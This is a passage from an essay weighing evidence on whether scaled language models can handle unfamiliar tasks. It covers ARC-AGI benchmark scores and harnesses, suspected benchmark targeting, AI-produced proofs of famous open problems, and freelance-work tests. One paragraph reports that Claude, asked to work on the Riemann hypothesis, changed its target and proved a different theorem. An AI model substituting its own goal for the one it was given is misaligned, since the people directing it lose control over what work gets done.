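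The winner of the first contest, in 2020, solved about 20% of the hidden puzzles with a program that tried combinations of handwritten operations. LLMs did worse. According to Chollet's figures, quoted by Willison (2024), GPT-3 scored 0% in 2020 and GPT-4o scored 5% in 2024, although labs had scaled up pretraining enormously in between. The foundation says that even the base models of March 2026 do poorly on ARC-AGI-1 without test-time reasoning. These results are good evidence for the claim that scaling pretraining alone will fail on the hard problems of general intelligence.

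### o3 and the second version

In December 2024, OpenAI's reasoning model o3 scored 75.7% on a set of 100 private ARC-AGI puzzles, which ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024) describes as meant to expose overfitting. A second run with 172 times the computation scored 87.5%, roughly halving the share of puzzles o3 got wrong. Chollet wrote that o3 showed an ability to adapt to new tasks "never seen before in the GPT-family models".

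OpenAI had trained o3 on the public training puzzles. That is their intended use under the contest rules, and each hidden puzzle has its own rule to work out. But o3 differed from GPT-4o both in how it reasoned and in how much it had practised the format, and it's impossible to tell from the scores alone how much each difference mattered.

ARC-AGI-2 followed in March 2025. It kept the grids, but its puzzles combine several rules and take people about 300 seconds each. A team from Nvidia won that year's contest with 24%. The team trained a 4-billion-parameter model on synthetic puzzles, then trained it a little further on the examples in each test puzzle, a technique called test-time training. Commercial systems without the contest's hardware limits did better. TechTalks' *Beyond raw intelligence* (2025) reports 54% for a system from the AI lab Poetiq, at $30.57 a puzzle, and 45% for Google's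 Gemini 3 Deep Think, at $77.16. By June 2026, Claude Fable 5 had reached 89.2%, according to ARC Prize's running table, *Results*.

The foundation doesn't take these scores at face value. *ARC-AGI-3* describes how a lab could train a model for the test's format. The lab asks a model to invent puzzles and solve them, checks the answers automatically, trains the model on the reasoning that led to correct answers, and repeats. After millions of puzzles, a puzzle in the hidden test set will usually resemble one the model has practised. The foundation believes that something like this happened, "either incidentally or intentionally". If so, the labs beat a test of adaptation by covering more cases, as premise 2 describes.

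Its published evidence is one line from Gemini 3 Deep Think's reasoning, which refers to colour 3 as green and colour 6 as magenta. ARC uses those colours, but the prompt mentioned neither ARC nor colours. The line shows that Gemini's training data included ARC puzzles. It doesn't show that Gemini was trained on millions of imitations, because the original puzzles have been public since 2019 and a model trained on text from the internet would learn the colours anyway.

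### Games without instructions

ARC-AGI-3, launched in March 2026, replaced the puzzles with games. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 cells in up to 16 colours and can press a few keys, undo a move or click on a cell. The player isn't told what the keys do or how to win. Each game starts with an easy level that works as a tutorial, and later levels combine what the player learned in earlier ones. The games contain no words, numbers or familiar pictures. They are turn-based, so quick reflexes don't matter.

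The foundation published 25 games as a demonstration and kept 110 hidden. It uses 55 of the hidden games to test commercial models and reserves the other 55 for its contest. In response to the suspected training on ARC-AGI-2, it made the hidden games harder than the public ones and gave them mostly different mechanics.

To check that two games were different enough, the developers asked whether one program could solve both and be at least 50% shorter than two separate solutions combined. Taken literally, this test would exclude only near-duplicates and allow games that share many mechanics. A program that solves both games can't be shorter than the shortest program for the more complicated one, so it can save half the length only if the two games are practically the same.

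The score depends on how many actions a player takes. If a typical successful person finishes a level in $h$ actions and the AI takes $a$, the AI's score for that level is

$$\left(\frac{h}{a}\right)^2$$

with a cap for levels where the AI does better than the person. Taking twice as many actions earns 25%, and ten times as many earns 1%. Later levels count for more. In a game with five levels, the first carries one fifteenth of the weight and the last a third. Thinking is free, and so is running a program, because neither changes the game. The score therefore measures how much experience of a new game a player needs, which is one part of Chollet's definition of intelligence. It leaves out everything the player learned beforehand.

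The foundation says that humans can solve 100% of the games. This means that at least two out of ten testers, members of the public seeing the game for the first time, completed every level. It doesn't mean that a typical person scores 100%. The baseline $h$ is the median among people who finished the level, so it excludes everyone who gave up. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates from the game logs that the average tester scored 48%. OpenAI benefits from a low human score, but this estimate is plausible given how the foundation chose the games.

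The choice of games favours people in another way. The developers reworked any game that fewer than two testers could finish, but had no matching rule to keep games that an AI finds easy. A low score for a model therefore shows that people are better at some unfamiliar games, but not that they are better at unfamiliar games in general.

### Eight months of scores

At launch, Claude Opus 4.6 scored highest with 0.5%, followed by Gemini 3.1 Pro with 0.4% and GPT-5.4 with 0.2%. These scores are so low that the models can hardly have got past the tutorials. The foundation stops a run once the model has used five times the human number of actions on a level. A model that finished only the first of five levels in every game, just before reaching that limit, would score $\frac{1}{15} \times \frac{1}{25}$, or about 0.27%.

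ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* (May 2026) draws on 160 recorded attempts at the public games. In the most common failure, a model noticed what an action did but didn't work out what it was for. In one game, Opus had found by its fourth move that one key rotates a container, and by its sixth that another dips it in paint. It never worked out that it could turn the container and then dip it to copy the pattern in the corner.

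The models also mistook new games for old ones. They explained what they saw in terms of Tetris, Frogger, Pong and many others, and then wasted moves applying those games' rules. GPT-5.5 played a game about combining keys as if it were Breakout.

Sometimes a model finished a level without understanding it. Opus completed the first level of another game in 37 actions while working from the wrong theory that a click teleports its character, an error that happened not to matter on that level. The second level required pushing and matching shapes, and Opus kept relying on the same theory and never recovered.

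OpenAI later found that the harness was partly responsible for these three failures, which look like the weaknesses critics describe. The paint game looks like a missing world model, the Breakout mistake like reliance on familiar cases, and the third failure like an inability to learn from experience. After every move, however, the harness discarded the model's hidden reasoning and kept only the moves and the model's brief comments. Once the conversation passed 175,000 characters, it also dropped the oldest messages. A single grid has 4,096 cells, so even at one character per cell the model could see no more than the last 42 grids. Without its earlier reasoning and, before long, its earlier moves, any model would have had trouble learning from one level to the next.

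In July, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8% with that harness. OpenAI then ran the model with two settings from its own products. One keeps the hidden reasoning, and the other, called compaction, summarises a long conversation instead of cutting off its beginning. With these settings, Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it produced about a sixth as much output. This doesn't show that Sol was better than Claude Opus 5, which had scored 30.2% a few days earlier. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* compares the two scores, but ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) gives 30.2% as the score on the standard leaderboard, which uses the harder hidden games.

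In September, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% in the standard harness. In the provider's harness, which uses the same kind of context handling OpenAI proposed in July, it scored 99.9% at high effort. At maximum effort in that harness, it needed fewer actions than the median successful tester on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average.

Other models soon followed. The standard scores for the last three models below come from Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*, and the June score from ARC Prize's *Anthropic Opus 4.8 is new SOTA on ARC-AGI-3*.

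| Model | 2026 | Standard harness | Provider's harness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | March | 0.5% | – |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | June | 1.5% | – |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | July | 7.8% | – |
| Claude Opus 5 | July | 30.2% | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | September | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | October | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | November | 81.2% | 97.7% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | November | 70.3% | 100% |

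(The foundation's table doesn't name the harness behind Claude's 97.7%, but it can't be the standard one, which gave 81.2%.)

Around the time it tested Opus 4.8, the foundation changed the standard harness slightly, rewriting the prompt to explicitly invite models to carry notes forward. This may have helped the later models, but it can hardly account for a rise from 1.5% to 81.2%.

### Astra's notes

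Astra made up a compact notation for its notes in each game. One note gives the turn, the player's coordinates, what the player is carrying and which way it faces. Another is a plan, "extend8 to3; retract10 to2; shorten8 to1", in which the numbers after the verbs stand for the colours of moving parts. ARC Prize had seen similar notes from other models but found Astra's unusually precise and dense. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol*, Opus 5 had already translated games into algebra in July and worked out equations for reflection without help.

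In a separate test, the foundation let Astra write and run programs. For a maze with guards, it wrote one program to find paths, others for combat and the guards' patrols, and another to compare its predictions with what happened. A system built on an LLM thus did something close to what LeCun's planner is supposed to do, so these results are hard to reconcile with the view that LLMs can't form a world model of an unfamiliar situation. LeCun could still answer that a few lines of code fully describe this world, whereas nobody can describe a kitchen that way.

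The notes also relate to the three failures the foundation had described in May. Astra recorded what actions were for as well as what they did, and carried the rules from level to level. Nobody has published an equally detailed count of the mistakes it still made in the standard harness, where it lost more than a third of the possible points.

### The harness or the model?

TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that Astra scored 96.7% in the provider's harness with reasoning effort set to "none". That is 34 points more than it scored in the standard harness at maximum effort. TNW also objects to the widely shared comparison between Astra's 99.9% and Sol's 7.8%, which TNW had made itself, because the two models used different harnesses.

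The objection to the comparison is correct, but the headline exaggerates, because OpenAI's models improved a great deal with either harness. In the standard harness, their best score rose from 7.8% to 62.7% in two months. With OpenAI's own settings, Sol reached only 38.3% on the easier public games, while Astra scored nearly 100% on the hidden ones.

With reasoning set to "none", Astra scored 96.7% in the provider's harness and 35.2% in the standard one. If "none" really means that the model does no hidden reasoning, then preserving that reasoning can't explain the gap, and most of it would have to come from the way the provider's harness handles a long history. In the standard harness, Astra also scored higher with "none" than with a little hidden reasoning (17.5%). This may be because a model that can't reason privately writes more of its thoughts in its notes, which the standard harness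 keeps.

Which harness is fairer depends on the purpose of the test. The standard one puts models from different companies under the same conditions, and the foundation thinks a future AGI should succeed in it. But the people who played the games could remember their thinking from a moment earlier, so a comparison with them should let the model remember too. The full recipe includes a harness, so a test of the full-recipe version of the failure claim should use one that suits the model. Chollet accepts that different settings raise "a potential parity issue", but is content as long as companies report the settings and the cost.

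A general-purpose memory is also quite different from software designed for particular games. Researchers at Duke University built a harness around three of the public games. With it, Opus 4.6 went from 0% to 97.1% on one game the harness hadn't been designed for, but stayed at 0% on another. Astra's provider harness contains nothing about the games, and OpenAI uses the same features in ChatGPT and its programming agent. Astra's success across 55 hidden games therefore can't be due to strategies that engineers wrote into the software.

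### Deliberate targeting

Success on these tests may still come from strategies that engineers trained into the network. In July 2026, a reader commenting on The Algorithmic Bridge, a newsletter about AI, argued that even a score of 100% would be irrelevant, because labs always beat such tests by building large sets of similar games and training on them. The ARC Prize Foundation's policy is to discount, as far as it can, gains from models prepared specially for ARC-AGI-3, including by training on synthetic lookalike games. But it tests models through the companies' public interfaces and can't see what they were trained on.

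The scores give the suspicion some support. Inkling 2 Small, from the company Thinking Machines, scored 81.7% on ARC-AGI-2 in November 2026 but only 2.55% on ARC-AGI-3. DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash scored 78.1% and 5.81% in October. Models with a general ability to work out new rules should have done better in the ARC-AGI-3 games. These two may have mainly learned the puzzle format of ARC-AGI-2, and the few models that do well on both tests may have also practised games. Another possible explanation is that the games also require a player to explore, choose a goal and remember hundreds of moves, and the smaller models may not be good enough at those things yet.

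As evidence from outside the benchmark, OpenAI reports that GPT-5.6 Sol beat a randomised daily challenge in *Slay the Spire 2*, a card game released after the model's training data ended. But the game is a sequel, and there is a lot of advice online about the original.

Even if the labs trained their models on thousands of invented games, the hidden games have their own rules, which the model has to discover during play. Someone who has played a thousand board games learns the next one faster, and most people would call this a useful general skill. In Chollet's terms it is broad generalisation, though not extreme generalisation. Such training would make the scores weaker evidence about work that looks nothing like a game, such as the bookkeeper's, but the scores would still contradict the idea that LLMs can handle only cases they have already seen.

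The foundation goes further in *ARC-AGI-3*, arguing that reasoning models succeed only when they know enough about the subject and the subject provides an exact check of whether an answer is right. Human reasoning, it says, isn't bound by knowledge of a subject. This seems too strong, because an intelligent person with no knowledge of law will reason badly about a contract. The foundation made this argument in April 2026, when its own games appeared to prove it. The games give exact feedback when a player completes a level, so Astra's success is compatible with the need for an exact check. It fits the need for knowledge only if practice on similar games counts as knowledge of the subject.

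### The contest of 2026

Besides commercial models, systems entered in the foundation's annual contest have also scored well on the tests. Entrants must publish their code and run their systems offline on limited hardware. Faisal reports that the foundation announced on 4 December 2026 that four teams had passed 85% on ARC-AGI-2. The winner, Yi-Chia Chen, competing under the name Fields Model, scored 91.25%, up from the previous winner's 24.03% a year earlier. EconoTimes' *Chen's ARC-AGI System Records 91.25% in Offline Puzzle Test* (2026) confirms that the score comes from the hidden part of the test. The company Tufa Labs won the ARC-AGI-3 track with 72.56%, but nobody won that track's $700,000 grand prize.

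*No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes one of the leading systems, which uses an open LLM with 176 billion parameters, compressed to fit the contest's hardware. To solve a puzzle, several agents write and test programs that could turn the inputs into the outputs, and another agent checks and revises their answers. In a game, an agent tests its guesses about the rules with short bursts of moves, and keeps files of confirmed rules, rejected guesses and reusable programs. The LLM's parameters don't change in response to the test games. On the contest's public leaderboard, the system scored 87.22% on ARC-AGI-2 and 75.56% on ARC-AGI-3. The ARC-AGI-3 run took nine hours on a single graphics card.

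This is a strong result for learning from written notes, at least where each game lasts a few hundred moves and its rules can be put into words. But it isn't a clean test of the network's own intelligence, because Frieder built the system for these two contests and some of its submissions used extra reinforcement learning. He attributes the scores to many complementary design and training choices, so by the foundation's standards, part of the credit belongs to his understanding of the problem.

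At the other extreme, Faisal reports that a network with 76 million parameters, trained from scratch, scored 35.69% on the public leaderboard for ARC-AGI-2. That is more than Nvidia's team scored on the private set a year earlier with a model over fifty times as large. Other small networks came before it. The Tiny Recursive Model, which won a 2025 award from ARC Prize, has only about 7 million parameters and scored about 45% on ARC-AGI-1 and 8% on ARC-AGI-2. In *44% on ARC-AGI-1 in 67 cents*, Vakde describes training a small network in an hour and a half on one consumer graphics card.

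In *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching*, Case and Danger describe a program with no neural network that searches for the simplest rule that fits a puzzle's examples. It solved 13.33% of the public ARC-AGI-2 puzzles at a cost of $0.000035 each. When they combined it with the Nvidia team's 2025 network, the combination scored 31.53% on the contest leaderboard, more than either had scored alone. This modestly supports Marcus's preference for hybrids.

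None of the small systems can write a letter or sort an invoice. Most of them learn from ARC's own training puzzles, which Vakde says contain every concept needed for the public evaluation puzzles, so the systems mostly recombine familiar ideas rather than find new ones. Their scores show that a system can solve a good share of ARC-AGI-2 without general intelligence, which weakens the test as evidence for LLMs. The small systems' results also weaken the test as evidence against LLMs. A network thousands of times smaller than a frontier model can reach 45% on ARC-AGI-1 after suitable practice, so GPT-4o's 5%, which once looked like proof that it lacked something essential to intelligence, may partly reflect unfamiliarity with the format.

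### Cost, and what the games leave out

Astra's 99.9% run cost $18,817 for 55 games, or about $342 a game. Human testers received roughly $12.78 for each game they attempted and another $5 if they finished it, so Astra cost about 19 times as much per game as a person who succeeded. The foundation calculates that the human brain uses 0.067 cents' worth of electricity per game. But OpenAI's price also covers chips, staff and profit, so that comparison makes people look far cheaper than they are to employ.

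Cost matters for an economic definition of AGI, but it matters less for the claim that scaling will fail, because prices tend to drop and the better harness was already cheaper. Astra cost $26,098 in the standard harness at maximum effort and scored 37 points less than in the better one. Frieder's system used a single graphics card, which suggests that a decent score doesn't require an expensive model either.

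A bigger limitation is that the games are narrow. The foundation acknowledges that they are deterministic and closed, which means that the same move in the same position always has the same result and that every level has a fixed goal. A player can find that goal by exploring. Few tasks at work are like that. If the bookkeeper sends the same stern letter to two clients, one may pay and the other may leave, and she can't start over with a friendlier letter. She also has to decide whether getting the money this month matters more than keeping the client.

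The human testers also had no way to write programs, while Astra could work out long plans before moving. This helped Astra because the scoring rule does not penalize thinking. The rule is reasonable for testing how much a player learns from each action, but it would be a poor guide to situations where time is short.

### What Chollet expected

Chollet's expectations have changed at least twice. Until late 2024 he thought that LLMs were making almost no progress on the ability that ARC measures, and the scores supported this view. After o3 he wrote, "All intuition about AI capabilities will need to get updated for o3". He still criticized pretraining, and o3 didn't contradict that criticism because its advance came from reasoning at test time.

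The foundation then expected ARC-AGI-3 to expose a longer-lasting gap. According to its post on Astra, which Chollet reviewed, ARC Prize predicted before the launch that an AI might eventually finish the games but would need many more actions than a person, because it would have to explore more. This was wrong for the frontier models, which generally play a game about as efficiently as people do once they understand how it works. The foundation describes the pattern as close to binary, with a model either grasping the mechanics or not.

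Chollet said after Astra that progress was running twice as fast as he had forecast, but the foundation had made clear at the launch of ARC-AGI-3 that even a perfect score wouldn't be proof of AGI. His view that pretraining alone would fail has held up well, though he underestimated how quickly reasoning, reinforcement learning and better harnesses would overcome the problem.

The speed of progress is some evidence against the full-recipe version of the failure claim. ARC-AGI-1 lasted five years before o3 reached 75.7%, ARC-AGI-2 lasted fifteen months before Claude Fable 5 reached 89.2%, and ARC-AGI-3 lasted less than six months before Astra reached 62.7% in the harder harness. If the recipe were close to a limit on unfamiliar tasks, each new version should have lasted longer. Labs may have targeted the later versions more deliberately, but the designers also had years of experience in making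 the tests harder to target.

Faisal reports that the foundation plans to launch ARC-AGI-4 in the first quarter of 2027. It will test what the organisers call the invention gap, with tasks that can't be solved without new ideas. Models will probably score badly at first, because the foundation describes the series as a measure of the remaining gap between AI and people, and designs each version accordingly. A low score at launch will therefore be weak evidence for the failure claim, but scores that stayed low through several generations of models would be much better evidence.

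## Solving open problems and doing work without a checkable answer

In the autumn of 2026, language models solved problems whose solutions nobody knew, whereas ARC Prize's designers know the solutions to even their most unfamiliar tasks. A lab can train a model on a million games that resemble a test, but not on a proof that no one has written. Tests using word problems with altered numbers had already ruled out the crudest form of premise 2, in which a model only returns stored answers. How much more the new proofs count against premise 2 depends on what was new in them, how much people contributed, and how much credit belongs to the programs that checked them.

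### A strange code for unique games

The Unique Games Conjecture, which Subhash Khot proposed in 2002, is about lists of constraints. Each variable takes one of $k$ values, and each constraint links two variables so that the value of one fixes the value of the other. If all the constraints can hold at once, a solution is easy to find: guess a value for one variable, follow the constraints from there, and try another of the $k$ values if that fails. The trouble starts when some constraints have to be broken, because it isn't clear which ones to ignore. Khot conjectured that for any small $\varepsilon$ and $\delta$ there is a $k$ for which it is NP-hard to tell lists where a share $1-\varepsilon$ of the constraints can hold together from lists where at most $\delta$ can. (A fast method for an NP-hard problem would also solve thousands of other problems that computer scientists believe have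 no fast method.)

OpenAI published its models' proof on 6 October 2026. *The Mathocalypse* (Aaronson, 2026) counts it among 372 major results released that day. The proof implies that, for a large family of optimisation problems, doing even slightly better than a standard approximation technique is NP-hard.

Proofs in this area usually need a code, which is a way of writing a value out at great length so that a checker can test it by reading only a few bits. The classic example, the long code, encodes the value 3 out of $k$ possible values as a table of the third bit of each of the $2^k$ strings of $k$ bits. The checker picks a string, flips each of its bits with a small probability, and compares the table's entries for the original and altered strings. If each bit has a 1% chance of flipping, the entries differ 1% of the time in a genuine long code, but about 6.4% of the time, when $k$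 is large, in a fake that records the majority of each string's bits. The checker can use this difference to detect the fake.

Dana Moshkovitz, a complexity theorist who had worked towards a proof for many years, told Aaronson, her husband, that OpenAI's proof "invents a completely new bizarre code with a noise test". She described the code as a crazy recursive construction, and it differs from both the long code and its compact relative, the short code. The noise test is an old idea. She still suspects that a more natural proof exists.

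Lean accepted a formal version of the proof before any person understood it. People's contribution to the proof is less clear, but *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) summarises a report that most of OpenAI's October results came from a single prompt. Human experts had also been making progress. *As AI Closed In on ‘Unique Games’ Proof* (Quanta Magazine, 2026) describes three computer scientists who rushed to publish their own milestone when they heard rumours of the AI proof.

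### Multiplicity for whole numbers

The Riemann hypothesis concerns the zeta function, which encodes the prime numbers. It states that all the function's non-trivial zeros lie on the line where the real part is 1/2 (Maier 2026, *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*). This gives the best possible bound on how far the count of primes can stray from its expected value. For example, there are about 37.6 billion primes below a trillion, and the hypothesis implies that the standard estimate is off by at most about 1.1 million. Alpöge and Claude also proved the generalised version for Dirichlet L-functions, relatives of the zeta function that track primes in sequences such as 3, 7, 11, 19 (primes that leave a remainder of 3 when divided by 4).

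Their argument descends from one that Sergei Stepanov used for an analogous problem in which polynomials replace whole numbers. To show that there are few points of some kind, Stepanov built an auxiliary function of degree $d$ that is zero at all $N$ of them. He made each zero count $m$ times by having the function's first $m-1$ derivatives vanish there as well. In the simplest case, where the function is a polynomial, it has at most $d$ zeros counted this way, so

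$$N \le \frac{d}{m}$$

and a larger multiplicity $m$ gives a tighter bound. Whole numbers have no obvious counterpart to $m$, because one can't differentiate a whole number. By Alpöge's account, the proof gets the effect of multiplicity from theta lifts, known operations that turn one highly symmetric function into another. It chains them together, and each link adds more multiplicity. Claude suggested a chain of $\sqrt{X}$ links for a sum over the numbers up to $X$, or a thousand links for the numbers up to a million. Alpöge expected this one line to astonish other mathematicians.

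The human contribution was large. Alpöge worked with Claude for months, combined two ideas that succeeded in a simplified setting, and directed the work to the corresponding full problem. But Claude was far ahead of him near the end, and he says he has little mastery of some of the theory the proof uses.

A proof that passes Lean's checks doesn't mean much if the formal statement differs from the famous one, so several groups also checked whether the two match. Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, compiled all 175,187 files, confirmed that the theorems rest only on Lean's three standard axioms, and ran a second checker written independently of Lean's own. Five days after the announcement, Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic used Claude to cut the proof from 17.4 million lines to about 76,000 without changing the theorem statements. A readable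 proof is taking longer. Rubinstein's guide, which he is writing with help from three AI systems, had reached 265 pages by 22 November and still relied on thirteen hypotheses that it didn't prove.

### A fluid that breaks down

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how the velocity $u$ and pressure $p$ of a fluid change:

$$\frac{\partial u}{\partial t} + (u\cdot\nabla)u = -\nabla p + \nu\,\Delta u + f, \qquad \nabla\cdot u = 0$$

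In this equation, $\nu$ is the fluid's viscosity and $f$ is an outside force, such as stirring. The Clay Mathematics Institute offered a million dollars for settling whether smooth motion can break down, and it accepts a proof of any one of four statements. The Next Web's *OpenAI publishes its Navier-Stokes proof* reports that OpenAI proved statements C and D, in which breakdown can happen under a smooth force. In the solution, the fluid starts at rest, and a vortex spirals inwards and stretches while its core shrinks, until it becomes singular in finite time.

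People chose the problems for OpenAI's run and when to start it, but did little of the mathematics. According to The Pioneer's *OpenAI says its AI has solved the Navier-Stokes Millennium Prize problem* (2026), the company gave an internal model all six open Millennium problems on 1 September, after hearing rumours that two of them had been solved. The run grew from about 100 agents to as many as 10,000 working at once, and produced its Navier-Stokes proof after 88 hours.

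The claim that the answer cannot have been in the training data is also least secure for the Navier–Stokes proof. Tristan Buckmaster of New York University had worked with Alpöge on closely related problems for nearly a year, partly in OpenAI's Codex, where they kept their drafts. In *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem*, Willison (2026) quotes OpenAI as saying that neither its researchers nor its agents saw the pair's work, but that it cannot rule out that de-identified data from their use of its products helped to improve its models. Buckmaster thinks it unlikely that a model given only the problem statement would choose the smooth-force route within days, since almost nobody else was attempting it. But the official problem lists that route as an option, and OpenAI says the two proofs differ significantly. The uncertainty about the training data makes the Navier–Stokes proof weaker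 evidence of what models can discover than the unique games proof is.

In November, Alpöge and Buckmaster, with heavy use of AI, proved the stronger result that a fluid can break down without any outside force. Tao (2026) notes in *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* that their proof followed one of the paths that experts expected. The first step is to find, numerically, an approximate flow that repeats its own pattern at ever smaller scales. If each repeat is half the size of the last, the equations imply that it takes a quarter of the time, so infinitely many repeats fit into $1 + \tfrac14 + \tfrac1{16} + \dots = \tfrac43$ times the duration of the first. The second step is to prove that an exact solution exists close to the approximate one.

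Lean also accepted OpenAI's September proof, which guarantees the theorem, but the written explanation may still be wrong. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, compared the written paper with the Lean code and found that they diverge. At one point the paper bounds a quantity using four extra derivatives where the Lean proof needs five. In a simpler test, they gave GPT-6 Astra a false proof that factored $x^3 - x^2 - x + 1$ as $(x-1)(x+1)^2$ and asked for a Lean version. Astra returned a valid proof with the right factors, $(x-1)^2(x+1)$. Bastounis and colleagues don't claim that OpenAI's written proof is wrong.

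### Combining, inventing and asking

A mathematician can do something new by combining known methods, inventing a method, or coming up with a new question or concept. Models have now clearly done the first. In May 2026 an OpenAI model refuted Paul Erdős's 1946 conjecture about how many pairs among $n$ points in the plane can be exactly one unit apart. According to Quanta Magazine (2026), it used ideas from a distant field. People improved on the result within weeks. The unforced Navier–Stokes proof also combined known methods, and it relied even more on a plan that people already had.

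The code in the unique games proof is the best candidate for a new method, according to an expert who had good reason to want the problem solved another way. The Riemann proof falls somewhere between combination and invention. Its parts were already known, but nobody had thought of using a chain of theta lifts in place of multiplicity. In March 2026 Tao told Patel that the Riemann hypothesis was prized because solving it would surely take either a new type of mathematics or a new connection between unconnected areas (quoted by Williams (2026) in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*). The proof seems to supply such a connection, though specialists have barely begun to read it.

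No model thought of the questions that the three proofs answer. Riemann posed his in 1859 and Khot posed his in 2002. A result from August 2026 came a little closer to a model posing its own question. An Anthropic employee asked Claude to work on the Riemann hypothesis, and Claude produced a different theorem, which raised the share of the zeta function's zeros known to lie on the critical line to 67.2%. Anthropic calls this an unintended by-product of the request. Claude had changed its target, but mathematicians had already been raising that percentage for decades.

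This gap is only weak evidence that models can't ask good questions, because labs have mostly asked them to solve famous problems, which make better announcements, and because no program can certify that a question is worth asking. *After Math* (De Toffoli and Duede, 2026) discusses whether mathematics is about to be "solved", as many people have said of chess. Mathematicians have to choose their goals, unlike chess players, whose goal is fixed. Choosing goals is close to the ability that ARC-AGI-4 is supposed to test.

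Premise 2 needs weakening again after these results. Zhao's tiny models couldn't apply a familiar operation twice unless their training included examples of this, but frontier models can combine methods from fields that specialists hadn't connected. This can still count as "covering more cases" if the cases include methods and ways of combining them, but then most human mathematicians also work by covering cases, and the premise no longer separates them from machines.

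### What the checker contributes

Sceptics reply that mathematics suits machines unusually well, because a program can check the answer and a failed attempt matters little. Improve the News' *OpenAI Reportedly Cracks 80-Year-Old Math Conjecture*, a digest of opposing views, presents a version of this argument about the Erdős result. On this view, the system succeeded by working through approaches that people found too tedious, and nobody published the number of failures.

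Some of the numbers are public for later results. OpenAI's September run solved one of the six Millennium problems it tried. The agents wrote roughly 300 billion tokens, about 170 billion of them on the other problems. Scientific American reports that, for the August zeta result, Claude tried 650 ideas that didn't work and had 60 copies of itself vet the approaches.

These are a lot of failures by human standards, but very few for a blind search. Suppose a proof needs 100 decisions in a row, and each offers ten legal moves, only one of which leads to a proof. There are $10^{100}$ routes. Ten thousand agents that each tried a complete route every second for 88 hours would cover about 3 billion of them. Lean wouldn't make such a search feasible, because it checks whether a step is valid, not whether it brings the proof closer to completion.

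By a rough estimate, selection explains little of the success. Picking one success out of 651 candidate ideas provides $\log_2 651$, or about 9.3 bits of information, roughly as much as two letters of the alphabet. The rest had to come from whatever produced the candidates. This estimate understates how much checking helped, since agents also reject bad steps within each attempt. But other copies of Claude did much of the vetting, so the model also supplied much of the judgement about which ideas deserved more work.

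Anthropic's *How the one-half result was found* (2026), a transcript of one sub-agent's work on zeta zeros, shows this in detail. Another copy of Claude had told the sub-agent to develop a particular idea. Over three and a half hours, the sub-agent found that the idea didn't work, then used the same mathematical object differently to reach a result by a route its instructions hadn't suggested. For Navier–Stokes, the agents had their argument before the 17 hours of Lean formalisation and verification began, so Lean can't have led them to it. The verification did let everyone else trust the proof without reading it.

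Luck is a poor explanation too. On 23 November Anthropic released a proof of Valiant's conjecture from the late 1970s, VP≠VNP, and OpenAI released its own later the same day. The conjecture says that the permanent, a close relative of the determinant, can't be computed with a number of additions and multiplications that grows only as a fixed power of the matrix size $n$. Aaronson (2026), in *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen*, gives the two lower bounds:

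$$\text{Anthropic: } e^{\Omega\left((\log n)^{4/3}\right)} \qquad\qquad \text{OpenAI: } e^{\Omega\left((\log n)^{5/4}\right)}$$

Both grow faster than any fixed power of $n$, and the difference between them suggests that the arguments also differ. If such results depended on a rare lucky success among many attempts, two companies would be unlikely to have them ready on the same day.

A better argument for the sceptic is that even if a checker doesn't find the proof, the model that finds it was trained with checkers. Reinforcement learning with checkable rewards could give a model a sense of which steps are promising. This is probably right, at least in part. A sceptic who argues this concedes that the recipe can produce invention, but predicts that it will do so only where answers can be checked. That prediction can be tested against models' performance on work that no program can mark.

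### Freelance projects

*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika et al., 2025) tests AI agents on 240 freelance projects that professionals had already completed, in fields such as architecture, animation and data analysis. An agent receives the client's brief and files and has to produce the finished work. Human evaluators compare its work with the professional's, and the agent succeeds if a reasonable client would accept its version as at least as good. In October 2025 the best agent succeeded on 2.5% of projects.

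Anthropic reported in its November 2026 announcement of Claude Fable 5.2 that the model succeeded on 41.3% of these projects, while Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra each succeeded on about 21%. No program can decide whether an animated advertisement is good enough to pay for, so the rise from 2.5% to 41.3% in thirteen months is strong evidence against the view that progress stops where automatic checking stops. GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3 with its provider's harness, yet it failed nearly four in five of these projects.

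Some of the rise may come from parts of the work that a program can check, such as whether a file opens or a drawing has the dimensions in the brief. Labs also train models on ratings from people and from other models, which can stand in for an automatic check if the ratings are good. Nobody outside the labs knows how much the newest models were trained on similar projects.

The index leaves out work that requires conversation with the client, and freelancers use much of their judgement in those conversations. The bookkeeper's sorting program would fit the index's format well, but her letter to the client who always pays late would fit less well because its result depends on what he does next.

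A success rate of 41% is also far more useful with a checker. If a model had an independent 41.3% chance of success on each attempt at a project, ten attempts and a perfect check would yield at least one acceptable result 99.5% of the time ($1 - 0.587^{10}$). Without a check, someone would have to read all ten drafts. Real attempts aren't independent, since a model that misunderstands a brief once will often do so again, but the comparison suggests how a moderate ability can look almost superhuman in mathematics, where answers can be checked, and unreliable in an office.

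### Judging research

Two tests of research judgement from 2026 seem to contradict each other. In *TASTE* (August 2026), Baig, Joren and Benton showed models 92 pairs of AI safety research proposals and asked which in each pair was better. The best model agreed with the experts' labels 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for people. Sarah Wang reran the test in November with three newer models. Two scored close to chance, and the third, GPT-6.2 Astra, scored below chance.

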